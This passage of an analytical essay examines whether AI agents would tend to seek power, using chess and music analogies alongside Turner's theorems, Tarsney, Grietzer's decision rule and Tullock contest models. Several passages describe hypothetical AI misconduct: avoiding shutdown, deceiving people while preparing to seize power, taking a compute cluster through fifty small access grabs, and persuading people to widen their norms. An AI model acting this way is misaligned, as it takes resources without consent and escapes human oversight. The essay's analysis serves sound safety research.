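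*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this for Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing acts. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing acts that collects as much reward as possible. The paper takes any reward function and considers every way of swapping its rewards between states, like the six ways of scoring the sounds. One act "tends" to be optimal over another if at least as many of these versions strictly favour it as strictly favour the other.

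The theorem applies when the futures that follow one act contain a copy of the futures that follow the other, once we relabel the states. The agent must also be able to reach each set of futures only by taking the corresponding act. The piano example meets both conditions, because we can match silence with C and still have G left over. The act that keeps more options open then tends to be optimal, however much the agent cares about later rewards.

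A related result covers agents that maximise long-run average reward. They tend to avoid ending up in any one state if they could settle in several others. Being switched off is usually such a state, so they tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it best to keep Pac-Man alive, even if they are unrelated to the game's score. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthened the result. In an example with a shutdown state and three other states to settle in, at least three-quarters of the versions of any reward function favour avoiding shutdown, while the earlier proof guaranteed only half.

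Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state *s*,

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step later is worth compared with one now. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. If each sound's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent has a power of 1/2 with the piano unplugged, since it can only get the reward for silence. With the piano plugged in, it has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

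The computer scientists Beal and Smith found something similar in an old chess experiment. They gave a chess engine a random value for every position, so the values held no information about which positions were good. The engine still played better when it searched further ahead. Having more moves available made it more likely to find a position with a high random value, so it tended to choose positions that gave its pieces more moves. Having more available moves, which chess players call mobility, also helps a player who is trying to win.

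None of this proves that agents will gather money or computers. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable worlds.

### Scoring the acts

Suppose the agent at the piano scores its acts instead of the sounds it hears. It can then choose between four sequences of acts, because pressing C on an unplugged piano is a different act from pressing G on one. There are 24 ways to give the four sequences 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. In 12 of them, the top score goes to a sequence with the piano plugged in, and in the other 12 it goes to a sequence with the piano unplugged, so the tendency disappears.

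Turner worked out the general case in 2021. He compared utility functions over everything an agent observes with utility functions over everything it does and observes. For the second kind, in a world without chance, as many versions of the utility function strictly prefer one initial act as strictly prefer any other. The proof pairs each history that begins with one act with a history that begins with the other, then swaps their scores, so whichever act was strictly better before the swap is strictly worse after it.

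In Turner's example, an agent looks at a grid of black and white pixels and flips one at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", meaning that its later acts no longer change anything it sees. With only four pixels, the comparison with flipping the second pixel looks like this:

| What the agent scores | Possibilities after "dying" | Possibilities after flipping the second pixel | Versions that favour staying alive |
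|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 1 | 16 | At least 16 in 17 |
| Everything it sees | 1 | About 3 × 10²⁹ | At least all but 1 in 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Everything it does and sees | About 3 × 10²⁹ | About 3 × 10²⁹ | As many as favour dying |

The first two rows include versions that are indifferent. In the model, the dead agent still chooses pixels, and in the last row each sequence of choices has its own score. Turner concluded that instrumental convergence comes from caring about what happens in the world. This is the strongest formal support for the hope that performance standards reduce the drive for resources. If an agent can value any pattern of acts, power is no more likely than weakness to help it get what it values.

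In 2023 Turner still considered the mathematics of this work correct but called it practically irrelevant to making AI safe. He argued that real systems aren't optimal, and that a reward function is a signal that shapes a system during training, not a goal the system has.

### Good playing is not an arbitrary pattern of acts

The 24 ways of scoring the acts include some strange standards, such as one that gives the highest score to pressing G on a piano with no power. Only four of the 24 rank both audible sequences above both silent ones, and all four favour plugging in. John Cage's *4′33″*, in which the pianist plays nothing, would need a different standard. So almost every standard for playing the piano well favours getting the electricity, although only half of all standards for acts do.

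Turner noted that if an agent's utility function over acts and observations is random, its best behaviour will look like random twitching. A pianist's standard is much narrower. It covers the sound as well as the finger movements, and it usually requires the pianist to make the sound, so miming doesn't count.

Inputs that merely improve the playing can also help by nearly all the standards in this narrow class, so two pianists who disagree sharply about what makes a good performance can still both want lessons. Suppose the judges at a piano competition mark accuracy and phrasing out of 100 but weight them differently. A pianist gets 60 for accuracy and 40 for phrasing. If a year with a teacher raises both marks, every judge will prefer the new playing. If it raises accuracy to 90 but lowers phrasing to 35, only judges who give phrasing more than about 86% of the weight will prefer the old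 playing.

The formal models also leave out the main reason chess players prepare, which is that they don't know the best move in every position. An optimal policy is by definition the best one available, and the agent in these models needs no resources to work it out. An optimal chess player would have no use for assistants, databases or a faster computer. Turner's tie therefore has little bearing on inputs that help an agent find or carry out good acts.

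The tie also depends on the agent having the same number of possible sequences of acts after each first act. Suppose a motorised cover hides a third key until someone plugs the piano in. The agent has three sequences with the piano plugged in and two with it unplugged, so 60% of the possible rankings favour plugging in, even though the agent still scores only its acts. Training has a similar effect, because a trained pianist can choose to play passages that a beginner cannot.

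Some inputs that greatly help a performer also reduce the performer's options. Haydn's 1761 contract gave him an orchestra but forbade him to write for anyone else without permission. A violinist who practises for 10,000 hours gives up the chance to become equally good at many other things. Power in these models means being able to do many different things, so wanting a great deal of one specialised input is different from wanting power. Seeking inputs comes closest to seeking power when the inputs are money and computing resources, which an agent can use for almost anything.

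### How much depends on the spread of goals?

Counting possible goals is a doubtful way to predict what a particular agent will do. Thorstad imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. For someone who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100, we can imagine a counterpart with the two values swapped, but that doesn't mean this person could easily have become a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, many more of the possible rankings favour a crime, yet the person is hardly any more likely to commit one.

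The count also depends on how we divide up the options. Thorstad describes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in, so designers would have an easy way to make agents harmless. Thorstad has sympathy for the reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much the same, but this reply abandons the counting of states that made shutdown look unattractive.

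Turner and colleagues accept that some versions of a reward function are more likely than others in practice, because designers try to specify a good one. Their best reply is that designers may find it hard to specify one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking, and that counting versions is a reasonable starting point for anyone who knows nothing about the goal. But Thorstad's objection also weakens the reassuring result about acts. Someone who trains an agent to play good chess doesn't choose its standard at random from all possible standards for acts, so we can learn little about the agent from the tie between those standards.

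In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines what follows if we know nothing about what a superintelligent agent wants. The paper's imaginary agent, Sia, has desires drawn at random. Our estimate of how much she likes a possible world is the same for every world, and learning how much she likes one doesn't change our estimates for the others. Gallow also allows Sia to care about which act she performs, which many formal models rule out. For example, if she wants to calculate the digits of pi, she might not want to stop calculating to seize resources.

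In a single choice, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. With three acts to choose from, each has at least a 25% chance of being her choice, so none can have more than 50%. If the strength of her desires follows a bell curve, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts with more predictable results, but Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally makes results more predictable. Over a series of choices, however, even an agent that may care about its acts tends to favour options that leave it more choices later. Suppose five prizes come up one at a time, and Sia can either take the current prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, there is an 80% chance that she will let the first one pass.

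Gallow doesn't find a general tendency to acquire resources or to survive. Sia leans towards playing Russian roulette if each round she survives brings another choice and the safe option ends the game. Gallow also warns against assuming that a superintelligent agent could gather resources while sacrificing little. A drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so we can't know the drawbacks without knowing its desires. If an agent wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would only keep you waiting. It would delay a pianist who is due on stage in five minutes in much the same way.

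The best answer to Gallow is to stop drawing goals at random. Clark (2026) takes this approach to shutdown in *The Veto Variable*. If a goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown makes success less likely, however likely the agent was to have that goal. The same argument applies to inputs. If a faster computer improves a program's moves, it helps the program meet a standard of good moves, whatever other agents might value. Clark concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". Chess and music provide some rough evidence about size. For example, doubling a player's hours of practice is associated with a gain of 73 rating points, while playing a Stradivari doesn't reliably improve the sound.

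### Can we rank inputs without knowing the standard?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks when we can call one position more powerful than another without knowing the agent's goals. He describes a position by the lotteries it offers, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose it. In the strongest case, the more powerful position extends the agent's choices in every direction, so the agent can take any lottery the weaker position offers and shift a little more probability towards the outcomes it prefers. Every agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes will then choose the more powerful position.

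Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can have this effect, since they make an agent better at pursuing whatever it wants. But this is an idealisation, because most real choices involve giving something up, and then each position may lack something the other offers.

Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover all such choices and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. In a chess version of the example, a player's next game could be brilliant, solid, dull or disastrous, and the player can hire one of two coaches. The first can rule out any one kind of game, leaving each of the others with a probability of one-third. The second can raise the probability of any one kind to one-half, leaving each of the others at one-sixth.

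| What the player wants | Chance of success with the first coach | Chance of success with the second coach |
|---|---|---|
| Anything but a disaster | 100% | 83% |
| Only a brilliant game | 33% | 50% |

The first player should hire the first coach, and the second player should hire the second. We can't say which coach gives a player more power until we know how that player judges a game. So even among agents that care about playing well, the best input can depend on how exactly they judge play. It is easier to predict that agents will seek general means such as money, because both players could use it to hire the coach they want.

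An agent's goals matter less to whether it seeks power when it has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that such a chance would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they already expect to do very well without that power or stand to lose a great deal by seeking it. Human musicians and chess players live among many powerful agents, none of whom can hope to control everything, so seeking power is risky for them and may mean giving up a quiet life.

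Tarsney also briefly considers agents with preferences about their own acts. An agent might dislike seeking power so much that it would never do it, which means no kind of power can attract every agent. But if we know nothing about the agent, Tarsney thinks it natural to suppose that it is as likely to be drawn to power-seeking as to be averse to it. Such agents might still choose power more often than not.

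This is consistent with Turner's tie because the two describe different agents. Turner lets an agent score each complete history separately, so it can give a high score to pressing C on an unplugged piano and a low score to pressing G, although both produce silence. Suppose instead that an agent adds a random score for the sound to a random score for the acts, and that silence gets the same sound score whichever key was pressed. Between a half and two-thirds of such agents then plug the piano in. The share is close to two-thirds if the sound matters much more to them than the acts, and close to a half if the acts matter much more. Caring about its acts can therefore weaken an agent's tendency to plug the piano in without removing it, as long as the agent also cares about what the acts produce.

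### From useful inputs to catastrophe

The evidence from chess and music has different implications for each of three claims that Thorstad separates. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

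Chess and music support a limited version of Goal Realization. Teachers, practice and decent instruments help players meet many different standards of good playing. The same reasoning applies wherever the quality of a performance depends on something the agent can acquire, though these two activities don't represent a wide range of goals.

Goal Pursuit has weaker support. Anand borrowed a powerful computer when he heard about Topalov's, and Gukesh gave up tournaments for training, but both also wanted to win a title and a lot of money. An agent that cared only about its future playing would have a reason to seek the same kinds of help, but it might not be willing to give up as much to get it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many goals, for example, but Gallow doesn't think the money is worth the time it would take to get.

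Nothing in the record of chess and music supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Topalov used a state-owned supercomputer with the government's permission, and even Suits' imaginary golfer George ruined only his own family. Diminishing returns explain some of this restraint, and they could also limit an AI that wanted to play well. But human performers also care about other things and couldn't take over the world if they tried, so their restraint is weak evidence of how a very capable agent that wanted only to play well would behave.

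Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues argue mainly that agents will tend to avoid shutdown, which is far weaker than saying they will want to disempower humanity. An agent that wants to keep its options open might even have a reason not to do so, because a world without people offers fewer agents to interact with. A chess player that valued good games against human opponents would have a reason to keep some people around, though not necessarily to leave them in control of the computers.

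The best reply in defence of the worry is that an agent doesn't need a strong desire for power to take it if doing so barely counts against the agent by its own standard. A slightly better performance could then be reason enough. A standard that covers only the playing does nothing to penalize taking power, but one that covers the agent's whole history of acts could penalize it heavily, by counting a sonata learnt on a stolen piano as a bad performance.

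## Do a practice's own standards rule out seizing resources?

A standard of good piano playing could count against using a stolen piano if it covered how the pianist got the instrument as well as how the music sounded. Grietzer thinks that people devoted to an activity already hold themselves to something like this, which he describes in The Gradient with the formula "promote *x* *x*-ingly". Gymnasts practise flips to get better at flips, and novelists revise chapters to improve their manuscripts. An artificial mathematician that promoted mathematics in this way wouldn't steal other people's computers, because stealing isn't a way of doing mathematics.

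### Advancing mathematics by doing mathematics

The agent Grietzer describes cares about the future. His mathematician wants mathematics to flourish in the years to come, and chooses present work partly for what it will lead to. Grietzer thinks the activity would be a kind of ritual without this concern. So the agent cares about the long term, which can create an incentive to acquire resources.

The adverb in the formula limits what the agent will do. Grietzer illustrates the danger of leaving the adverb out with an AI that wants to be as transparent as possible over its lifetime. People might later make the AI less transparent, so it has a reason to seize power first, and to deceive them while it prepares. An AI that promoted transparency transparently could not carry out that plan.

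Grietzer claims that an AI with the same attitude to mathematics would care about influencing the future only through excellent work. Other mathematicians would check the work, teach it and build on it. The AI might well end up with more computing power, but only because people who admired its proofs gave it some.

Grietzer also doubts that such an agent has any total to maximise. In the ten-season example, the agent acquired inputs because it added up the quality of its performances, but Grietzer thinks sums like this quickly lose their meaning outside the practice. Suppose someone believes that Aristotle, or the Indian philosopher Dharmakirti, did the best philosophy ever. Should they fill the universe with separate civilisations designed to repeat classical Greece or India? Grietzer considers this a bad question with only arbitrary answers. A philosopher needs to compare the ways a piece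 of work might affect the future of philosophy, but never has to compare whole universes.

A chess player can care whether a new opening idea will lead to good games without having a view on whether a trillion chess clubs would be better than a billion. An agent with the same attitude would lose much of its motive to copy itself. It would keep more of its motive to get a faster computer, since chess players compare deep games with shallow ones all the time and a faster computer could help it play deeper games.

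### Why good work has to lead to more good work

Grietzer takes his main example from the mathematician Terence Tao, who holds that the very best mathematics is part of a larger story, building on earlier achievements and leading to many further pieces of good mathematics, often of different kinds. Grietzer adds that it usually has qualities that are easier to judge one at a time, such as elegant proofs, clear exposition and strong theorems. He compares this kind of excellence to health. A tiger that is healthy now is likely to be healthy in five minutes, because its body maintains itself.

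From this he derives what he calls the material efficacy condition. A practice can have its own standard of excellence only if, among the acts that belong to the practice, the most excellent are also roughly the best at producing later excellence. The condition applies just to acts within the practice, so it is compatible with the possibility that lobbying a government for a new research institute would do more for mathematics than any proof. It implies only that a mathematician choosing between pieces of mathematics loses little by choosing the best one.

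The condition is meant to explain why an agent that has the attitude would keep it. Training strengthens whatever succeeds, so if good mathematics didn't produce results, an AI under pressure to produce them would drift towards other methods. Grietzer thinks those methods carry their own danger. If a government sets up a secret police force to protect democracy and pays it for every agitator it reports, the force may grow and distort the government's aims. An agent that built a separate system to gather resources for its mathematics would run a similar risk.

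Grietzer says the condition holds only roughly and in ordinary circumstances. In his exception, a billionaire promises to donate $100 billion to research mathematics if Jacob Lurie, a leading mathematician, does some long division by hand. The long division would then be the most useful mathematics anyone could do for the future of the subject, even though it would be among the least excellent.

Milder versions of this are common wherever someone else controls the funding. Haydn had an orchestra through a post in which he also had to write his 120-odd baryton trios. Whatever their merits, a composer free to choose would probably not have written so many. When an input matters a great deal and its owner has odd tastes, the work that most helps later work may not be the best work.

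Grietzer argues that we should usually influence a practice by contributing to it, because the practice's own way of selecting among attempts at excellence is better than any individual's theory of where it should go. He also concedes, more importantly for the worry about AI, that this may not deter a "god-like optimizer" that can simulate the development of whole civilisations. The argument is therefore weakest for the very capable agents that most concerned Bostrom and Omohundro.

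### Where does the activity end?

Grietzer is less sure about what counts as doing mathematics. He asks whether a mathematician working on a proof with pen and paper is practising mathematics when she picks up the pen, turns a page, takes the bus to her office, or buys amphetamines. He then asks the same about an artificial mathematician that opens a console for running Python code, searches the web for new papers, or harvests Earth for computing power. He describes the prospects for a safe AI mathematician as good, "but not simple".

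Every act in the two series could help with the proof, so usefulness can't be the test. The type of calculation can't be the test either, because an AI could run the same search on its own computer, on a thousand rented computers or on a thousand stolen ones. The owners agreed to the rental and not to the theft, but mathematics has no standard that covers their agreement.

Some mathematics also leads directly to power. Anyone who found a fast way to factor large numbers would have done excellent mathematics, and could also read much of other people's encrypted traffic. Publishing the method would clearly be part of mathematics, and using it to break into a data centre would not. But we draw that line because of what we think about breaking in, not because of the standards of mathematics.

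Grietzer suggests that a single person's or AI's mathematical practice may have a unity like that of a living thing. We could then distinguish what happens inside the practice, including its growth, from supplies and enhancements that come from outside. This distinction works fairly well for people. A mathematician develops from the inside by working through exercises, while a new office is a supply from outside.

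The distinction is harder to apply to software. Topalov's 112 processor cores were clearly outside him, since he had to learn what they found and then play the moves himself. The same cores are closer to a brain for a chess program that runs on them. More cores would let the program do more of what it already does, so one could describe getting them either as growth or as taking in supplies.

If only work on the problem itself counts as mathematics, stealing a cluster is excluded, but so are getting a pen and taking the bus. An agent that needs a pen must then follow some other standard to get one, and if that standard is based only on results, it could again justify stealing. If anything done for the sake of the proof counts as mathematics, then getting a pen, taking the bus and harvesting a planet all qualify. Grietzer concludes that every practice needs a support practice, an activity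 that supplies or maintains it from outside, and he relies on general virtues such as honesty and kindness to restrain that activity.

### A decision rule with two limits

Grietzer also proposes a rule for choosing between acts, the compromise between present and later quality mentioned earlier. He first published it in *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* (2023). In symbols, the agent chooses the act *a* with the highest

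*U*(*a*) = *f*(quality of *a*) + *g*(expected total quality of the agent's later acts, given *a*)

Both *f* and *g* have upper limits, and the limit on *g* is lower. Suppose the limit is 10 for *f* and 3 for *g*, and an artificial mathematician can either continue its proof or seize a computer cluster.

| Act | Quality now (at most 10) | Later quality (at most 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly on the proof | 8 | 1 | 9 |
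| Seize the cluster, which doesn't count as mathematics | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Seize the cluster, which counts as part of the proof | 8 | 3 | 11 |

If seizing the cluster isn't mathematics, the agent refuses by a wide margin, however large the prize, because even a million future theorems can add at most 3 points. Without the lower limit, a large enough prize would always win. The agent will still make small sacrifices. For example, it would spend part of the week learning to use a proof checker if that scored 7 now and 3 later, because the total of 10 beats 9.

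If using the cluster counts as part of doing the proof, however, the agent seizes it, for a total of 11. Only the first number in the calculation has changed, but that number depends on what someone decided to count as doing the proof, so the rule is only as reliable as that decision.

In his 2026 essay, Grietzer states the rule for qualities such as kindness, which can apply to anything an agent does. For mathematics, he relies mostly on the agent keeping to mathematical acts. This difference matters if the rule is applied to mathematics or chess. Suppose a chess player's next game is three weeks away. On a strict view, neither reading a book about openings nor stealing a computer is playing chess, so both score 0 now. Reading the book perhaps scores 1 later, and stealing the computer scores 3. The player steals the computer, since doing so gives up no good play.

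A kind agent would not have this problem, because theft is unkind and could score −10, whereas by the standards of chess theft is merely not chess. To give the right answer for the player with three free weeks, the standard must either count honest preparation as a form of good chess or give theft a negative score. Counting preparation requires a wider boundary that still excludes the theft, while giving theft a negative score requires a value from outside the game.

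An agent could also take over the cluster gradually. Suppose it can gain control in fifty steps, such as asking for slightly more access than it needs or keeping a login for a day too long. It still spends most of its time on the proof at each step, so each step scores 6.5 as mathematics. The prospect of the cluster adds the full 3, for a total of 9.5, which beats 9 every time. So an agent that would refuse to steal the cluster in one act would still steal it in fifty small steps. A single plainly bad step would stop it, which is some protection, but a careful agent could look for a route without one.

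Grietzer mentions a version with a third term for the later acts of all other agents, which would let a mathematician care about other people's mathematics too. With a limit of 1 on the third term, seizing the cluster could score at most 4, so the agent would still refuse, as long as the seizure didn't count as mathematics.

### Can good playing pay for itself?

Practices need money, instruments and reputation, which Grietzer calls capital. An agent that keeps to good work may gather capital more slowly than one that seeks power directly. Grietzer thinks training can produce a stable commitment to a practice only if some excellent acts typically make up for most of this shortfall by creating capital useful to the practice. Otherwise, the agents that seek power first will end up doing better work as well.

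His example is an actor who wants to achieve great theatre acting. The actor could become president of the United States and use the fame to attract great directors, or could start in a regional theatre after high school and act well, so that better and better directors offer work. The second route brings skill and a reputation among directors, which are much less useful than the presidency for most purposes but are what an actor needs.

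Chess seems to meet this condition at the top. Good results bring invitations, sponsors and prize money, and a player's standing attracts help that money might not buy, as when Carlsen, Kasparov and Kramnik all offered to help Anand. Further down it is less clear. Kasimdzhanov said that coaches and seconds often make a better living than players, so a strong grandmaster who needs money may do better by helping another player prepare.

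If we assume that the equation Gobet and Campitelli fitted to Argentine players describes how one player improves, we can use it to roughly compare four hypothetical players. Each starts with 1,000 hours of practice, and we compare them after 20 years. Players without funding practise for 15 hours a week and players with funding for 25, both for 50 weeks a year.

| Route | Hours after 20 years | Rating compared with the first player |
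|---|---|---|
| Plays throughout without funding | 16,000 | 0 |
| Plays well and wins funding after ten years | 21,000 | +29 |
| Earns money for ten years without practising, then returns | 13,500 | −18 |
| Gets a fortune in one year, then returns | 24,750 | +46 |

The slow detour through money is a mistake even if all that matters is strength after 20 years. The quick fortune gives the best result, but it beats winning funding through good play by only 17 points, an expected score of about 52%. Good play roughly makes up for the lost opportunity, as Grietzer's condition requires. This is partly because each extra hour adds less than the one before. If returns didn't fall, or if an agent could get its fortune in an afternoon, the quick route would look much better.

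Good work helped Haydn find publishers and Beethoven win his annuity, and it helps some young violinists borrow a Stradivari. But the record is bound to look favourable, because we remember the musicians for whom this worked. Some musicians also need capital before they can show what they can do. If Swan is right that an unknown soloist can hardly get a major concerto engagement without a violin worth at least six figures, a gifted player with a cheap violin may never get the chance to earn a better one.

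All these routes depend on other people noticing good work and rewarding it. A chess program's best move brings it more computing power only if somebody likes the move and has computers to spare. An agent that could easily take computers, and whose work went unrewarded, would be unlikely to meet Grietzer's condition.

### Would an agent moved by virtues want power?

In 2025, MacDermott asked whether AIs motivated by virtues would still want to take over the world unless we gave them exactly the right virtues. Taking over the world hardly seems the best way to be a loyal friend, or even a friend with some slightly different quality. MacDermott had in mind a competent agent that often chooses acts for their results, but in the service of an outer process that tries to embody certain virtues.

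Worley replied that power is useful whatever the goal, because an agent with more power would be more able to behave virtuously. On this argument, even an agent that valued being an equal partner with others could gain a lot of power and then enforce equality on everyone. One response was that a virtuous agent simply takes the virtuous action, without optimising for virtue. Worley asked how anything could take virtuous actions without optimising for virtue.

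MacDermott thought this was the central issue. An agent could work hard now to embody a virtue more fully later, or it could embody the virtue now and give up some of that later ability. Both kinds of agent are conceivable, and MacDermott admitted that we still need an argument about which to expect. Grietzer's rule describes an agent between the two, and the lower limit on later quality keeps it closer to the second.

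Worley's point about usefulness is probably right, but it is much weaker than the claim on which, according to Thorstad, the fear of AIs disempowering humanity depends. Worley also liked the idea of a virtuous AI, but worried that unless designers could define virtue very precisely, they would get a system that pushed towards its target as hard as it could.

Gillen thought that MacDermott's description of the agent assumed away most of the difficulty. If we knew how to keep a planning system serving an outer process, we could probably use the same technique to keep it serving us. Gillen also pointed out that an agent seeks only as much power as its task requires, which may be very little if the task is easy and bounded. A chess player who wants to win a simple endgame needs no extra resources, while one who wants to play the best chess ever seen could always benefit from more computing power.

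MacDermott answered that serving a virtue might limit the acts an agent considers, but agreed that this needed a more detailed account. Gillen responded that the same holds for any subgoal, whether or not it serves a virtue. If you want to dry a sweater so that you can wear it tonight, you won't choose a method that ruins it. This makes virtues less of a special case, and means they need less special explanation. A pianist who wants a better instrument for a concert next week won't choose a plan that leads to arrest before the concert, but might still choose a theft that nobody will discover.

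The commenter tailcalled doubted that virtues could drive a general intelligence. Someone who cares about results can predict what each act will lead to and pick the best, but according to tailcalled, virtue has no such general method. To make a program loyal, a programmer would have to think of the situations a loyal friend might meet and write code for each one. The program wouldn't seek power, because the programmer could make any exceptions that seemed right, but the work would grow with every new situation. By contrast, when a chess program searches ahead, the value it gives to each piece influences nearly all its moves without dictating any particular one.

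Manheim objected that this misunderstands virtue ethics. Aristotle's virtuous person has practical wisdom, which includes knowing an act's consequences, and uses intelligence to work out what being a good friend requires in a new situation. tailcalled accepted that a virtuous agent could predict consequences, but still wanted to know what rule it used to turn predictions into choices. Manheim didn't give one, arguing instead that anything that makes decisions has an implicit utility function. The two then disputed what such a function would show.

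Grietzer's rule may be what tailcalled asked for, since an agent can apply it to any act for which it has a quality score. Producing those scores is hard, however. In chess, an engine or a jury can score moves and games, but neither has been used to rate acts such as buying a computer.

### Is the formula empty?

One reader of *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* called the formula "meaningless, or tautological" and asked for a formal definition. Grietzer pointed to his decision rule and added that the formula gives a robust motive only when *x* is self-promoting, meaning that a higher-quality act reliably raises the expected quality of later acts. The reader still thought the definition was circular because it wasn't built on mathematical axioms or measurements.

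That requires too much. If acts can be rated independently, the rule isn't circular, since an agent following it would refuse a score of 0 now and 3 later when it could have 8 now and 1 later. But much depends on the ratings, which the rule assumes are already available.

Another reader observed that we can call a whole stretch of behaviour good science, but probably can't say that one elementary step was science and the next was ethics. The reader thought Grietzer was therefore right to use ratings of quality. If so, the result may also depend on how long a stretch we rate. A jury rating six months that include a theft and a brilliant proof may well give a high rating because of the proof, while a jury rating only the day of the theft would have no mathematics to admire.

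One reader of the 2026 essay in The Gradient's newsletter edition asked what it would mean for a machine to be excellent as a machine. If its nature is to optimise, the formula becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which rules nothing out. The reader also accused Grietzer of inconsistency for warning against imposing outside standards on a practice while imposing human virtues on machines.

Grietzer's essay suggests an answer. By a "natural" form of agency he means, among other things, one that is stable and that training can easily produce, so he doesn't need to find out what machines are really for. Nor does a chess program need a mechanical kind of excellence. It can play good chess by human standards, just as a pianist from any country can play Haydn well. But the objection does show that the formula restrains an agent only if *x* excludes certain means, since an agent that promoted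 power powerfully would be as dangerous as one that simply wanted power.

Another newsletter reader wondered whether the argument would still work with more than one agent. Grietzer's efficacy condition requires that following his rule should normally be competitive with pursuing the same quality directly. But the condition compares the acts open to one mathematician, so it doesn't cover how an honest mathematician will fare against a rival that takes other people's computers. Anand could respond honestly to Topalov's cluster because somebody offered to lend him a better machine. An agent without such an offer would have to accept the disadvantage or change its methods.

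Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like a human brain, raised a more basic doubt when a commenter recommended Grietzer's formula to him in a discussion of *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). He replied that people who do difficult and new things usually care directly about the result. He granted that plenty of mathematicians think of mathematics as a good and praiseworthy activity, but he expected whoever solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, to be desperately curious about why it was true or desperate to be famous. He called this a lightly held opinion.

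A proof found by an AI can't settle the disagreement by itself, because the system could have found it either by wanting the result or simply by having learnt to do mathematics well. Byrnes's view fits what Suits wrote about games, since a chess player has to try to win to be playing at all. If Byrnes is right, a very capable AI mathematician will want theorems as well as good mathematics, and its designers will have to balance the two motives. Byrnes considers such a mixture the obvious plan but isn't sure it would work.

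His reason for doubt also applies to what counts as part of a practice. An AI that wanted both to respect people's norms and to get some result might gradually persuade them to change the norms, while thinking of this as helpful advice. People do change their minds about what belongs to an activity. For example, chess professionals now treat months of engine analysis as a normal part of preparing for a match. An AI that was already the world's best mathematician and wanted more computing power would be well placed to convince its colleagues that acquiring it was part of mathematics.

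## Can rules on preparation and equipment remove the incentive?

Federations, orchestras and racing authorities often set rules on how performers may prepare, and the performers may want such rules. For example, Schelling, in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, quotes a 1969 magazine report that ice hockey players would not choose to wear helmets, partly out of vanity and partly because many thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. But in secret ballots they almost always favoured a rule requiring helmets, according to Taipei Times (2005). A player who takes off his helmet may gain an edge over opponents who keep theirs on, but if everyone does it, nobody has an edge and all the players are in more danger.

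Spending can work the same way. Frank (2005) argues in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* that people get into arms races over spending because they care more about their relative standing in some areas of life than in others.

### A contest between two spenders

Economists often describe such races with the Tullock contest, named after Gordon Tullock. Dietl, Franck and colleagues, for example, apply it to professional sports leagues. Two equal players compete for a prize that is worth *V* to each of them. If one spends *x* on preparation and the other spends *y*, the first player's chance of winning is *x*/(*x* + *y*), and the expected gain is

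*V* × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

Spending one more dollar raises the player's expected prize by *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² dollars, so the player gains by spending more until this falls to one dollar. Equal players will spend the same amount, so *y* = *x* and the condition becomes *V*/(4*x*) = 1, or *x* = *V*/4.

Suppose the prize is $200,000, the sum that a win in Geneva pays. Each player spends $50,000, still wins half the time, and so expects to gain $50,000. If neither spent anything, each would expect to gain $100,000. But neither can safely stop, because a player who spends nothing loses to an opponent who spends a dollar. The waste is worse if small differences in preparation matter more. If a player who spends *x* against an opponent who spends *y* wins with probability *x*²/(*x*² + *y*²), each spends $100,000 and the expected gain is zero.

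In this model, both players would welcome a spending limit. A limit of $20,000 would leave their chances even and save each of them $30,000.

So far, preparation has only helped players win the prize. Now suppose that it also improves their play, and that spending *x* thousand dollars gives a player an improvement they value at 10√*x* thousand dollars. Players then have two reasons to spend, and each player's equilibrium spending rises from $50,000 to $100,000.

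| Rule | Each player spends | Value to each of playing better | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Limit of $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $125,000 |
| No spending allowed | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |

The players still want a limit on preparation, but not a complete ban, because a ban would leave them no better off than having no rule. Spectators who enjoy good chess and don't pay for the preparation would want a higher limit than the players do.

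An agent that cares only about the quality of its play would spend $25,000 in this example, because each further dollar would add less than a dollar's worth of quality. It would spend the same amount whatever its opponent spends, since the opponent's new computer doesn't make the agent's own moves any worse. A limit of $25,000 would therefore not change this agent's behaviour. The rule removes only the spending that comes from rivalry.

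This holds only if the agent's idea of quality doesn't involve comparison with other players. An agent that wants to play the best game of the tournament is again competing for rank, even if it doesn't care who wins.

### Shuffling the pieces: Freestyle chess

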